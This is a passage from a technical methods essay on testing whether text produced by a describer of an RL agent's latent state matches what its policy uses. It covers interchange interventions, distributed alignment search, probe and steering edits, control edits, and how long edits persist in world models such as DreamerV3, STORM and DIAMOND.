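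Even a few judging errors matter, because the most worrying outcome, a change in behavior that the text does not reflect, is rare. Suppose the judge misreads 5% of the texts, at random and in both directions. For the first describer above, about 3.4 of the 68 joint successes would be miscounted as this outcome, and about 1.9 of the 2 real cases would still be counted correctly. The count would rise from 2 to about 5, while the agreement rate would fall only from 86% to about 82%.

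A describer that samples its words can also change its description without any edit. If it names the left room in 90% of samples and the right room in the other 10%, two samples from the same state disagree 18% of the time. An experimenter who compares one description from before the edit with one from after it would mistake many of these differences for effects of the edit. The experimenter should instead draw perhaps 20 descriptions from each state and compare how often they name each room.

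Suppose the share of descriptions naming the right room is 10% in the base run, 90% in the source run and 70% after the edit. The edit has then moved the description $(70 - 10)/(90 - 10) = 75\%$ of the way to the source run. The experimenter can calculate the same figure for the action, using the policy's probabilities or repeated runs from the edited state. If the action has moved only 30% of the way, the edit has affected the description much more than the action, even though it moved both toward the source run.

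### An edit that the describer is bound to notice

The describer takes the edited vector as its input, so a change in the text may only show that the describer's output depends on the numbers the experimenter changed. The problem is worst if the experimenter used the describer to find the edit. They could search for the direction in the latent state that most reliably turns "left" into "right" in the text, then report that the text changed as intended for 95% of the edits. That success rate mostly reflects how well the search worked, and would be just as high if that direction had no effect on the policy.

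A trained network may hold decodable information in many places where it doesn't use it. In a 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to judge how the meaning of one sentence relates to that of another. Using probes, small networks trained to read information out of BERT's activations, they could decode the relation between the objects of the two sentences at nearly all the locations they tested. When they swapped activations, however, only a few of those locations affected BERT's answer in the expected way. An experimenter who chose where to edit by how well a describer could read each location would therefore have many candidates, and most of them might have little effect on the behavior.

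One remedy is to choose the edit target without using the describer. The experimenter could search for a part of the latent state that changes the agent's choice of door when edited, settle on it, and only then look at the descriptions on new runs. The text's success rate is then informative, because the search did not favor edits that the describer responds to. However, the search selects for edits that the policy responds to, so the action's success rate is no longer a fair measure of how often the policy uses the key's location. This seems acceptable if the main question is how many changes in behavior the text misses.

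The opposite question is how often the text reports information that the policy doesn't use. A target chosen for its effect on the policy is poorly suited to answering it, so the experimenter needs to select a target without using either the text or the action. A Dreamer agent's world model also predicts images, which could be used instead. The experimenter could look for an edit that moves the key in the predicted image of the rooms with their doors open, and then check whether the text and the action change.

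The other remedy is to describe a later state. The experimenter edits the state at step $t$, lets the agent continue for $k$ steps, and gives the describer $s_{t+k}$. By then the memory has updated several times, so the describer does not receive the inserted values directly. If the description still names the new room, the agent's computation has carried the change forward.

There are two difficulties with this. First, once the agent has turned right, the describer may infer the key's room from the turn, as Barker and Leonetti's translator could. The experimenter can avoid this by having the describer read a step before the paths separate. Alternatively, the experimenter can force the same actions in the edited and unedited runs while the describer is reading, and test the policy's own choice in another copy of the run. Second, the world model may carry forward a trace of the edit that the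 policy never reads. A description of a later state shows that the change persisted, but the experimenter still has to check whether it affected the agent's choice.

### An edited prediction compared with a simulated agent

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) encountered the circularity problem and added a second test to address it. They edited a model that observes an agent, rather than the agent's own latent state, and the model outputs a list of probabilities instead of text. But they compared an edited model's prediction with what an agent does after a corresponding edit.

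The agents are simulated pedestrians on a map with 24 places in six categories, such as food and study. A pedestrian picks a category according to its preferences, then picks a place in that category that it believes is open. The observer is a neural network that receives the pedestrian's past paths and the beginning of the current one. It outputs two lists of 24 numbers, one for how strongly the pedestrian prefers each place and one for whether the pedestrian believes each place is open. A final component, the goal head, uses these lists and a summary of the current path to give each place a probability of being the destination. Training used the pedestrians' true preferences and beliefs from the simulator, so the experimenter knows what each number should mean.

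In the first test, Doering and colleagues replaced only the list of preferences. When the new list put all its weight on one category, the predicted probability of that category halfway along the path rose by 0.34 on average. This effect is clear but expected, because the goal head had learned to use exactly this list. They also say that such edits show how the goal head responds, but do not establish that a real agent would respond the same way.

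In the second test, the simulated pedestrian received the new preferences or beliefs corresponding to the edit and chose a destination again. The edited observer's top prediction matched the pedestrian's choice in 6% to 22% of cases, and its top five predictions included that choice in 33% to 47%. Predictions matched most often after edits to preferences, in a version where training included pedestrians with many false beliefs about which places were closed. The rates there were 18% to 22% for the top prediction and 43% to 47% for the top five. In every other condition, they were at most 10% and 37%.

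Guessing at random among 24 places would give 4% agreement for the top destination and 21% for the top five, but that baseline is too easy to beat because some destinations are more popular than others. The researchers therefore shuffled the pedestrians' new destinations among comparable cases, which keeps popular places popular but breaks the link between each prediction and its own case. For the top five, the real pairings agreed more often than the shuffled ones in every condition, with p-values of at most 0.0016. These p-values don't measure the size of the gap, and with at least 2,400 cases per condition, even a modest gap could produce values this small. The 62% in the table of invented swaps is a similar baseline, the average agreement after shuffling the texts among the swaps.

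Doering and colleagues expected low agreement for the top prediction, because several destinations are still plausible halfway along a path. This explains less of the low agreement for the top five. After a change of category, the pedestrian chooses among at most four places. An observer that fully adopted the new category would rank those places first, so its top five would always include the pedestrian's choice. The actual rate never exceeded 47%. The observer probably kept some of its old prediction because it still received the first half of a path that led towards the old destination. A describer that receives the current image or the planned actions along with the latent state could keep its old description for the same reason.

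The low agreement could also come from the edits. The observer and the pedestrian are separate systems, so the researchers had to make each edit twice, and a preference list in the observer may not mean quite the same thing as the pedestrian's own preferences. The key agent's test doesn't have this problem because the describer and the policy read the same edited vector.

The study also shows how easy it is to count too many cases as independent. In another test, the researchers edited the observer's list of beliefs to mark the pedestrian's destination as closed. For pedestrians the observer knew from training, this lowered the predicted probability of that destination by about 0.015 on average. The p-value was 0.0001 when they treated the 206 walks as independent, but 0.052 when they first averaged the results for each of the 15 pedestrians. The same problem could arise with 100 swaps that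 all start from the same ten base runs. A describer that fails on one of these runs may fail on every swap made from it, so the uncertainty in the agreement rate depends more on the number of base runs than on the number of swaps.

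## Which part of the latent state should be edited, and how?

Researchers have to find the projector $P$, which determines what an interchange intervention copies. For the key agent, the ideal $P$ would keep only the information about which room the key is in. Approximations range from replacing a whole component of the latent state to adding a single direction. Broader edits are more likely than narrow ones to include the information the policy uses, but they also carry over more of the other differences between the two runs.

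### The whole state, the memory or the code

Replacing the whole latent state is a good test of the experimenter's code, though it can't show whether the describer and the policy use the same information. The edited agent should act as it did in the source run, apart from random variation in its choices. If it doesn't, interpreting a smaller edit is pointless. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen ran this check on a world model of two colliding discs. They added the full difference between two hidden states to the first state, and the model reproduced the second state and its predictions almost exactly in all 1,536 test cases.

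The next smaller target is one component of the state. In Dreamer, the memory $h$ is the obvious choice, because it has to retain the key's room once the doors are closed. If the experimenter replaces $h$ before the encoder runs, the encoder computes $z$ from the new memory and the current image, as it did when Benfeghoul and colleagues adjusted $h$. If the experimenter replaces $h$ afterwards, the old $z$ remains and may still partly encode "left". The policy and the describer then receive a contradictory state, and they may disagree only because they weight its two parts differently.

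Editing $z$ alone makes less sense at the closed doors. The policy receives the edited code immediately, and the code enters the memory at the next update, but the encoder then draws a new code from the next image. An edit to $z$ has more effect during the glimpse of the key, when the agent first receives the information. But swapping the code then is almost the same as showing the agent a different image, and showing a different image can't reveal separate traces.

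Copying all of $h$ also transfers every other difference between the runs. If the agent in the source run stood closer to the right wall, the edit also changes the remembered position of the agent in the base run, which may go right for that reason. The source run should therefore match the base run in everything except the key's room. Liu and Chen's pairs of runs had the same history and measurement noise up to the edit. For the key agent, the experimenter would also have to force the same actions after the glimpse, or the two runs could diverge.

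Some evidence suggests that a much smaller target could be enough. Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, found that the agent relies on sparse memory representations. Parts of the network with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters kept full task performance. Sobotka also used these parts to modify the agent's behavior, with an average success rate of 90%.

These interventions mask or change the network's weights, while a latent edit leaves them unchanged. Changing the weights affects every later step and creates a slightly different agent, whose latent states are new to the describer. The results may help an experimenter decide which numbers in $h$ to edit, but the 90% figure does not measure how often a latent edit would succeed.

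### Learning a subspace from swaps

Copying individual numbers fails when a network spreads a fact across several of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only if both are 1. Its two hidden numbers are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

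$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The network outputs yes if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8, which happens only for the inputs (1, 1), where the sum is 1.88.

Suppose the base input is (0, 1), the source input is (1, 1), and we want to copy only the first input, which should change the answer to yes. Copying $h_1$ gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers no. If we first undo the rotation, the first coordinate is exactly $x_1$, and copying it gives the correct answer. The network stores its two inputs along separate directions, but those directions don't line up with individual hidden numbers.

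In a trained agent nobody knows the right rotation. Distributed alignment search learns it from swaps, and Wu and colleagues used a version of this method on Alpaca. For the key agent, it would work like this:

1. Collect pairs of base and source runs, and use the causal model to work out which door $A^{*}$ the agent should choose after each swap.
2. Choose where to edit, for example in $h$ just before the agent turns towards a door, and choose how many dimensions $k$ to swap.
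3. Start with a random rotation $R$. Rotate the base and source states, copy the first $k$ coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate back. The projector is therefore $P = R^{\top} D_k R$, where $D_k$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates.
4. Give the edited state to the policy and use cross-entropy to measure how far its action probabilities are from $A^{*}$.
5. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to lower this error, leaving the agent's weights unchanged, and repeat steps 3 to 5 many times.
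6. Measure the accuracy on new pairs of runs.

The gradient has to pass from the action back to the edited state. This is easy if the next action reveals the choice of door, because only the policy lies between the edited state and that action. If the edit came twenty steps before the action, the experimenter would also need gradients through the simulator, or would have to rely on the world model's own predictions.

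Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network that receives four objects and outputs whether the first pair and the second pair have the same relation, equal or unequal. The causal model has one variable for each pair. In the first layer, the learned subspaces reached up to 100% accuracy, while the best result from searching through groups of individual neurons was 60%. In the third layer, the learned subspaces were close to chance, so the choice of layer mattered a great deal. These accuracies were measured on the same swaps used to learn the rotation, so they may be a little high.

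The search is also more likely to find an accidental effect when the hidden state is large. When Geiger and colleagues ran the search on networks with random weights, accuracy rose above chance once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. For a memory of 1,000 numbers, the search has 999 adjustable values even if it swaps only one direction, so a hundred pairs of runs would not be enough to rule out a chance fit.

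The search could also find the wrong variable. It tests only whether a subspace leads to the correct door, so a direction that stores "turn right" would do as well as one that stores the key's room. Including low-battery agents in the training swaps helps to rule this out.

A subspace that seems to encode one fact may also contain several facts that determine it jointly, rather than the fact itself. In a BERT model that compared two sentences differing by one word, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to encode whether one of these words implied the other. Swapping it gave the expected answer every time. A second search inside this subspace then found separate representations of the two words, with about 97% accuracy. Later layers could have computed the relation from these representations. For the key agent, an apparent "key's room" subspace might hold the direction the agent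 was facing during the glimpse and the side of the image where the key appeared.

### A four-dimensional edit in a world model

Liu and Chen chose their target in a system that had no policy or describer. Their world model has a hidden state of 192 numbers and predicts how two discs move in a square arena. It receives noisy measurements of the discs' positions and velocities for the first five steps and again at the step of the edit.

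To find the target, they simulated the same motion twice and changed one velocity component of one disc in the second version, at step 7. The difference between the model's two hidden states shows how it represents the change. They collected 1,024 of these differences and applied singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the directions accounting for most of the variation in a set of vectors. The first $r$ directions make up what they call the carrier, $U_r$, and the edit is

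$$s' = s + U_r c$$

The coefficients $c$ come from a linear formula fitted to the same examples. Its inputs are the current positions and velocities and the requested change, such as making one disc 0.132 faster to the right. Once fitted, the method therefore needs no source run, unlike an interchange intervention, but the values it inserts are predictions and can be wrong.

After each edit, the model predicted the next 12 steps without further input. Of the sizes tested, $r = 4$ was the smallest that met the criteria set in advance; 1 and 2 failed. Four is also the number of velocity components that the edits could change, two for each disc. We would expect roughly this result if the hidden state responded to each component in its own direction. The paper doesn't claim that it does, and warns against concluding that the model's state is four-dimensional.

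The researchers then repeated the procedure unchanged on three newly trained models, fitting a separate carrier for each. When neither version of the motion included a later collision, 87%, 100% and 71% of the edits passed all the checks, and the third model missed the required standard. When there was a collision, the figures were 91%, 92% and 97%. Random edits of the same size did not meet the target criteria in any model.

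Liu and Chen also used the same carrier to change both velocity components of one disc at once, though they had fitted it only to single changes. The median pass rate was 90%, compared with 97% when the model received the new velocities as an ordinary measurement. In models also trained on double changes, the rates were 98% and 99%, respectively. If this worked in the key agent, an experimenter could learn separate edits for the key's room and the battery level, apply both, and check whether both changes appear in the text. The evidence so far covers only small changes to the two velocity components of a single object.

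The four directions are a good place to insert an edit, but the researchers estimated that only about 2% to 3% of its influence stays within them after one step, because the model spreads the rest through its hidden state. A describer that reads a later state would need to rely on other directions to detect the edit.

A carrier might be harder to validate in Dreamer, because Liu and Chen judge edits by the model's predictions. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) compared the latent states that world models predicted with those they inferred after receiving the real observations. On simple control tasks, DreamerV3 could earn high rewards even when its predicted states matched the inferred ones poorly. An edit may therefore have the right effect on the predictions without changing the agent's actions, or have the intended effect on the actions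 despite looking wrong in the predictions. The same concern applies to *RolloutFaith*'s comparison of editing methods, which also measured DreamerV3's predictions.

Predicted images are not always available to inspect either. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* includes two Dreamer variants, NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, that learn without reconstructing images.

### Directions found by a probe

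A probe is usually the quickest way to find a target. The experimenter records latent states from runs where the key's room is known and fits a linear classifier. Its score, $p(s) = w \cdot s + b$, is positive if the key is on the right. The smallest edit that changes this score to a chosen value $p^{*}$ is

$$s' = s + \frac{p^{*} - p(s)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

A world model's latent state can be edited by shifting it along the directions found by linear probes. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang fitted such probes to IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models trained on Atari games. The probes could read object positions and scores, and these shifts changed the models' predictions.

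The edit assumes that the best direction for reading a fact is also the direction in which the agent stores it. The two directions can differ even when the state has only two numbers. Suppose the state is $(k + n,\, n)$, where $k$ is −1 if the key is on the left and +1 if it is on the right, and $n$ is the brightness of the room. A probe can recover $k$ exactly by subtracting the second number from the first. To change "left" to "right", the formula adds (1, −1) to the state, but moving the actual key would add (2, 0).

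Suppose the describer also subtracts the two numbers, but the policy uses only the first. The describer receives the full change and names the right room, while the policy receives only half of it, which may not be enough to make the agent choose the other door. The description would then seem to report information that the policy doesn't use, even though moving the actual key would have changed both the description and the agent's choice.

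Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, similarly found that a direction can influence a model's output without giving much control over its answers. They asked language models questions about cause and effect, some with made-up evidence that contradicts common sense. Using pairs of opposite questions, they found a direction in the hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B that separated the two questions in each pair. Removing this direction shrank the difference between the model's outputs for the two questions by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But shifting the state along the same direction changed the accuracy of the yes/no answers by at most 2.5 percentage points.

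Removing a direction shows that something in the network depends on it, but an edit test needs a direction that can turn one answer into the other. Ding and Zhang point out that their finding that the shift failed applies only to the sample size and edit strength they used, so a different edit might still have worked.

Probes also read some facts more accurately than others. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured the errors of nonlinear probes as a percentage of the error from probes trained on shuffled data. In most conditions, the errors were 0% to 7% for positions but 3% to 22% for velocities. A good edit would probably be harder to find for an object's velocity than for its position.

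The most precise test of a decoded belief uses a small transformer. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich and colleagues generated symbol sequences with two interacting automata, which are simple machines with known rules. The symbols do not reveal an automaton's internal state directly, but an exact Bayesian filter can use the rules to calculate how likely each internal state is after any sequence. It can also calculate the correct next-symbol probabilities from any belief about the two automata.

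A linear probe recovered the transformer's beliefs almost perfectly. The researchers then patched the belief about one automaton and compared the transformer's next prediction with the filter's output for the new combination of beliefs. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the error expected from an edit with no effect and the transformer's ordinary prediction error. Partial edits produced intermediate predictions. The method did not steer some other processes well.

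With an exact filter, an experimenter could also test whether a description expresses the right amount of uncertainty. Suppose the key agent has a faulty camera that shows the correct room 80% of the time. If both rooms were equally likely at first, one glimpse of the key in the right-hand room justifies 80% confidence that it is there, and two such glimpses justify 94%. The experimenter could use latent states from these two kinds of run to make one edit for "probably in the right-hand room" and another for "almost certainly in the right-hand room". They could then test whether the second edit leads to a description that expresses more confidence, and whether it makes the agent less willing to check the other room.

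### Edits that are larger than any natural change

Steering adds a fixed vector to the state, $s' = s + \alpha v$. The experimenter often calculates $v$ from the average activations in runs with a certain property, then tries different strengths $\alpha$ until the behavior changes. In Okcu and colleagues' experiment, steering worked no better than adding a vector in a random direction. Steering can work well when $\alpha$ is large, but the edited state may then look nothing like a natural one.

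Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering vectors with natural changes in two language models. In one task, the models translated English words into Spanish. The correct prompt contained ten examples, and a second prompt contained the same words with the translations shuffled. They built a steering vector from correct prompts and added it at one layer while the model processed a shuffled prompt. As a reference, they copied the correct prompt's last-position activations at that layer and every later one.

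In Qwen, on a task of changing verbs to the past tense, the steering vector produced 54% of the reference effect, but it was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for the two prompts. In Llama, on the translation task, it produced 82% and was 26 times as long. When Shih and colleagues scaled the vectors down to natural size, the vectors had little effect. Copying the natural activation at one layer produced less than 2% of the reference effect. They had chosen tasks, layers and strengths for which steering worked well, so the results don't show how often this happens.

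The weak effect of the natural activation may be partly specific to transformers, whose later layers can attend to the shuffled examples earlier in the prompt and undo a change made at one position. Dreamer's policy can't do this because it receives only the latent state. Copying $h$ alone could still fail in a similar way if the old $z$ encodes the original room.

An oversized edit is hard to interpret. Suppose an agent's memory holds 1,000 numbers and its policy chooses the door from a weighted sum of them. The cosine similarity between a random direction and these weights is typically about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03. An edit 77 times the natural size in a random direction therefore changes the sum by about $77/\sqrt{1000} = 2.4$ times as much as a natural-sized edit pointing exactly along the weights. Almost any vector of this length could change the agent's choice if it pushes the sum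 the right way.

The describer is vulnerable in the same way. If both the text and the action change after such an edit, the vector may only happen to overlap with what the describer and the policy each read from the latent. If only one changes, the vector may have pushed the other in the wrong direction. Real policies and describers are more complicated than this, and extreme inputs make them even less predictable. In the standard Dreamer design, each number in $h$ stays between −1 and 1, so a large steering vector can create a memory that no run would produce. The describer was never trained on such states and may just output a common sentence.

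The experimenter should therefore report the size of each edit relative to a natural change:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert s' - s_{\text{base}} \rVert}{\operatorname{median} \lVert s_{\text{source}} - s_{\text{base}} \rVert}$$

The median is over matched pairs of runs that differ only in the key's room. An interchange intervention is never larger than the full difference between its own two runs, because orthogonal projection never lengthens a vector. A small edit can still create an unnatural state, for example by combining a memory of the left room with a code for the right one.

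Steering may also push the agent towards an action without changing what its latent state represents. Shih and colleagues tested for this with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model that updates a state move by move and writes down each result. They edited the model's internal representation of one result, within a 16-dimensional subspace, and left the text unchanged. If the edit changed the state, the model should apply the next move to the new state. It did so in 80% and 91% of cases in two versions of the task, compared with about 2% when they edited random subspaces of the same size. When they changed the next move, the model's result changed accordingly.

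In the first version of the task, a steering vector produced the desired next state in 64% of cases. The two edits had similar effects on the output but changed the model's activations very differently. The steering vector's update was more than twice as large, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace.

For the key agent, the next step would be to change the battery level. An edit that changes the remembered key's room should send an agent with a full battery to the right, but an agent with a low battery should still go to the charger on the left. An edit that only pushes the agent towards the right door may send it right whatever its battery level. If the description still places the key on the left after this second kind of edit, it may be correct. Counting it as a failure would penalize the describer even though the experimenter changed only the action.

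### Control edits

Every edit replaces numbers in the latent state, and the replacement itself can disturb the agent. Four controls help separate this disturbance from the effect of the inserted information. In the examples below, the key is on the left in the base run.

| Control | What the experimenter inserts | Expected result | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-swap | The base run's own values | Text and door stay the same | A coding error or random variation |
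| Random donor | Values from an unrelated run with the key on the left | Text and door still point left | Other differences between runs affect the result |
| Random direction | A random vector as long as the real edit | Text and door stay the same | The edit's size matters more than its content |
| Irrelevant fact | The wall color from another run | Only the description of the walls may change | The edit target contains more than one fact |

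Ding and Zhang took 42 yes-or-no questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered incorrectly and replaced its hidden state at the last position with the state from a matched question, the donor. The model then answered 24 of them (57.1%) correctly. With a random donor, it still answered 13 (31.0%) correctly. Because the original answers were all wrong, any change of answer counted as a success. The matched donor's content can therefore explain at most the difference of 26 percentage points. The edit was also made near the end of the network, so it may have carried over the donor's finished answer rather than the reasoning that led to it.

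The key agent has the same problem because it chooses between only two doors. If an edit damages the memory and the agent picks a door at random, it will follow the source run half the time. If the experimenter chooses random donors from all runs, about half will have the key on the right and may change the agent's choice for the correct reason, so the donor in the table has the key on the left.

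Without controls, an overly lenient scoring method can also go unnoticed. Liu and Chen tried to move a disc by 0.05 to 0.20 units in an arena about 9.5 units wide. The edit passed the basic prediction check in all three models, but so did a random edit of the same size and no edit at all, because the change was so small that the original prediction was already close enough. The intended edit was also not clearly better than an edit aimed at the wrong disc, so Liu and Chen did not count position edits as a success, though the same approach had worked for velocities.

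The experimenter should run each control on both the description and the behavior. Suppose a random vector never changes which door the agent chooses but changes the room named in the text in 25 of 100 runs, while the real edit changes the text in 80 of 100. Up to 25 of those 80 changes might have happened with any vector of that size. An experimenter who checked only the door could mistake a fragile describer for one that reports information the policy doesn't use.

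## How long does an edit last once the agent carries on?

Suppose an edit to the key agent passes all of these controls, and the description immediately places the key in the room on the right. Twenty steps later, the agent goes through the left door. The description may have reported information that the policy doesn't use, or the edit may have faded by then. If it faded, a description read at the door would have named the room on the left again, matching the agent's action.

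A description comes from the latent state at one step, but behavior takes many steps, and the agent computes a new latent state at each one. Before interpreting a mismatch between description and behavior, an experimenter needs to know how long the edit lasts. The best measurements so far cover only what world models predict after an edit.

### Gains at the edit and afterwards

Yao and colleagues built *RolloutFaith* to measure how much of an edit's benefit remains once the editing stops. They tested three world models that carry information forward in different ways. DreamerV3 uses its memory and code, while STORM uses a transformer that reads a stored history of earlier steps. DIAMOND uses a diffusion model to generate each image from the last four and has no other memory. The tasks were Crafter, the platform game CoinRun, and Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart.

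Each model first received real images and then predicted four steps on its own. The researchers edited the next prediction once and let the model predict eight more steps without new images. An unedited copy ran with the same actions and random draws. They scored each predicted image against the real one from 0 to 100, for example by how many map tiles it showed correctly in Crafter. If $q(k)$ is the score $k$ steps after the edit, the immediate and sustained gains are

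$$\text{ISG} = \mathbb{E}\left[q_{\text{edit}}(0) - q_{\text{base}}(0)\right], \qquad \text{SSG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\big(q_{\text{edit}}(k) - q_{\text{base}}(k)\big)\right]$$

As a reference, the researchers inserted values computed from the real image at the moment of the edit. In DreamerV3, they replaced the code probabilities predicted from memory with those the encoder computed from the image, and left $h$ unchanged. They compared this reference patch with ten fitted editors, which had to infer the correction from training examples. The editors included probe directions and Liu and Chen's carrier.

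The reference patch improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, and its sustained gain was larger than the best fitted editor's in eight. The table shows its average gains in points, which can be compared only within a task.

| Model | Task | At the edit | Average of steps 1–8 | At step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 8.02 |
| DIAMOND | Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 12.71 |
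| DIAMOND | CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 1.47 |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| DreamerV3 | Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DreamerV3 | CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| STORM | Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 1.97 |
| STORM | Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 8.09 |
| STORM | CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 2.65 |

In six combinations, the gain was smaller at step 8 than at the edit, and for DIAMOND on CoinRun it was no longer clearly above zero. In the other three it grew, possibly because early errors can build up. A pole predicted at slightly the wrong angle drifts further from the real one at each step, so correcting it early makes a bigger difference later.

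One STORM prediction in CoinRun shows why an edit's lasting effect should be measured against an unedited copy. The reference patch raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0%, slightly below where it had started, but the unedited copy had fallen to 61.3%, so about a third of the original gain remained. Yao and colleagues picked this case because it showed a clear repair followed by a decline. On average, STORM kept 43% of its immediate gain in CoinRun.

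An edit's immediate effect can even be the opposite of its later effect. For DreamerV3 on Crafter, the researchers also tried a reference patch from images that were eight steps out of date. The patch lowered the score at the edit by 0.48 points but raised the average over the next eight steps by 0.42.

The fitted editors were much less reliable, and many of their gains were too small to distinguish from zero. In 68 of 90 cases, the sustained gain was lower on the test data than on the validation data, and in 25 of these the edit appeared to help on the validation data but did harm on the test data. Each editor had only 15 to 36 training events per task, so more data might help. Some edits were too small, and others pointed in the wrong direction. If a fitted edit has no effect on the key agent's choice of door, the experimenter should check that it worked at all before concluding that it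 faded.

These scores all come from predicted images, not from descriptions or the policy's choices, so an edit could still be visible in the predictions after it stopped affecting what the agent would choose.

### Where the edit persists

To find out which part of the state carried the edit forward, Yao and colleagues reset one part to its unedited value one step after the edit. They left the rest alone and measured the remaining gain over steps 9 to 24. If the gain disappeared, the edit had probably persisted through the part they reset. These are the results for the reference patch on Cartpole:

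| Model | Nothing reset | Newest image or code reset | Memory or earlier images reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 12.88 | −1.20 | 11.97 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| STORM | 5.54 | 2.44 | 2.74 |

The effect depended on the newest image in DIAMOND, and on both the newest code and the stored history in STORM. In DreamerV3, it depended almost entirely on the memory $h$, although the edit had changed only the code $z$. The edited code entered $h$ at the next update, and after that the original edit to $z$ was hardly needed to sustain the effect. DreamerV3 showed a similar pattern on the other two tasks, though the gains were smaller.

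Resetting one part combines values from two different runs, which could disturb the predictions. To check for this, the researchers made random edits of the same size in DreamerV3 on Cartpole. Resetting the memory then caused a drop of only 0.15 points, compared with 1.10 after the reference patch.

This has a likely consequence for the key agent, though the study did not test it. Resetting the code is similar to what happens when a live agent receives its next image and the encoder draws a new $z$. If an edit survives mainly in $h$, a describer that relies mostly on $z$ might soon return to "left" while the policy still reads "right" from $h$. (The encoder also receives $h$, so the new code may keep some of the edit.)

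Yao and colleagues also tried to make edits last longer. One of their editors, LoReFT, learns a small subspace and the values to write into it. The ordinary version is trained to improve the edited image. A delayed version lets the unchanged world model run for four more steps and is trained to improve those later images. It did better than the ordinary version at the edit in only three of the nine combinations, but did better over the next eight steps in five and over steps 17 to 24 in six. Its largest improvement was for DIAMOND on Cartpole, where the sustained gain rose from 0.32 to 3.24 points. But for DIAMOND on CoinRun, it lowered the score by 8.67 points at the edit and by an average of 1.17 over the next eight steps.

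If the key agent chooses its door twenty steps after the edit, an edit chosen for its effect on the next step may be the wrong one. In four of the nine combinations, the fitted editor that did best after one step was not the best over eight. If an edit is instead chosen for its later effect, the state right after it may be a poor place to read a description.

### An edit that moves instead of fading

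A probe may lose track of an edit that is still present. In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) tracked the four-dimensional velocity edit from their earlier paper in their world model of two colliding discs. They took the difference between the edited and unedited hidden states and measured how much of its squared length remained in the original four directions. After one step, the median share was between 0.8% and 13.7% in three trained models.

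They then calculated where those directions should have moved. At each step, the model's update has a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives showing how a small change in each number affects every number one step later. Multiplying the Jacobians along the unedited run carries the original directions $U_0$ forward:

$$U_k = J_{k-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\, U_0$$

The moved directions captured 87% to 97% of the difference after one step and 88% to 98% after twelve. So the edit stayed concentrated in a few directions, but they changed at each step and depended on the run.

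A two-number state shows how this can mislead an experimenter. Suppose each update turns the state by 90 degrees, from $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$, and an edit adds (2, 0). The difference from the unedited run is (0, 2) after one step and (−2, 0) after two. A probe that reads only the first number would detect no edit after one step and the opposite edit after two, even though the size of the difference never changed. A describer trained only on states from the moment of the edit could fail in the same way, but one trained on states from many steps might learn the later encodings.

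Chen and Liu also tested whether the moved edit could still redirect the model's predictions. At a later step, they took the unedited state, added the difference they had calculated from the Jacobians, and let the model continue. They compared the result with a run where the disc really had the new velocity. A score of 0 means no improvement over the unedited run, and 1 means as much improvement as the original edit gave. Nine trained models each had two median scores, one for runs with a changed collision and one for runs without. These ranged from 0.74 to 1.03, and 17 of the 18 were above 0.85. Three models that used an LSTM, a different kind of recurrent network, scored 0.89 to 0.99, though their edits used six dimensions and came directly from the run with the new velocity.

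The Jacobians describe small changes well but can predict the full edit's effect poorly. When Chen and Liu used derivatives from the unedited state to predict that effect on the next eight steps, the median error was between 19% and 116% of the actual effect. Their world was also very simple and involved no actions.

For the key agent, the experimenter should compare the edited state with the source run's state at the same later step, since the source run shows how the agent encodes "right" by then. The experimenter could also fit a new probe for that step. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) deals with a similar problem in drones whose normal control is temporarily interrupted. A probe trained on uninterrupted flights may do worse after an interruption because the drone's memory has lost the information or now encodes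 it differently. The study therefore also tests each kind of flight with its own probe. If a new probe succeeds where the old one fails, the information is still there.

### When new images contradict the edit

A live agent keeps receiving images, but the edited models in the experiments by Yao and colleagues and by Chen and Liu did not. New images should overwrite an edit to a visible fact sooner than an edit to a remembered one, but this is only an inference, which these experiments did not test.

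The inference starts from how an ideal observer updates its beliefs. *Engagement Process* (2026) gives the standard rule, which first predicts how the world has changed and then corrects the prediction using the new observation:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto O(y_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_{s} F(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the world, not the agent's latent state. $F$ is the probability that the world moves from $s$ to $s'$, and $O$ is the probability of observing $y_{t+1}$ when the world is in $s'$.

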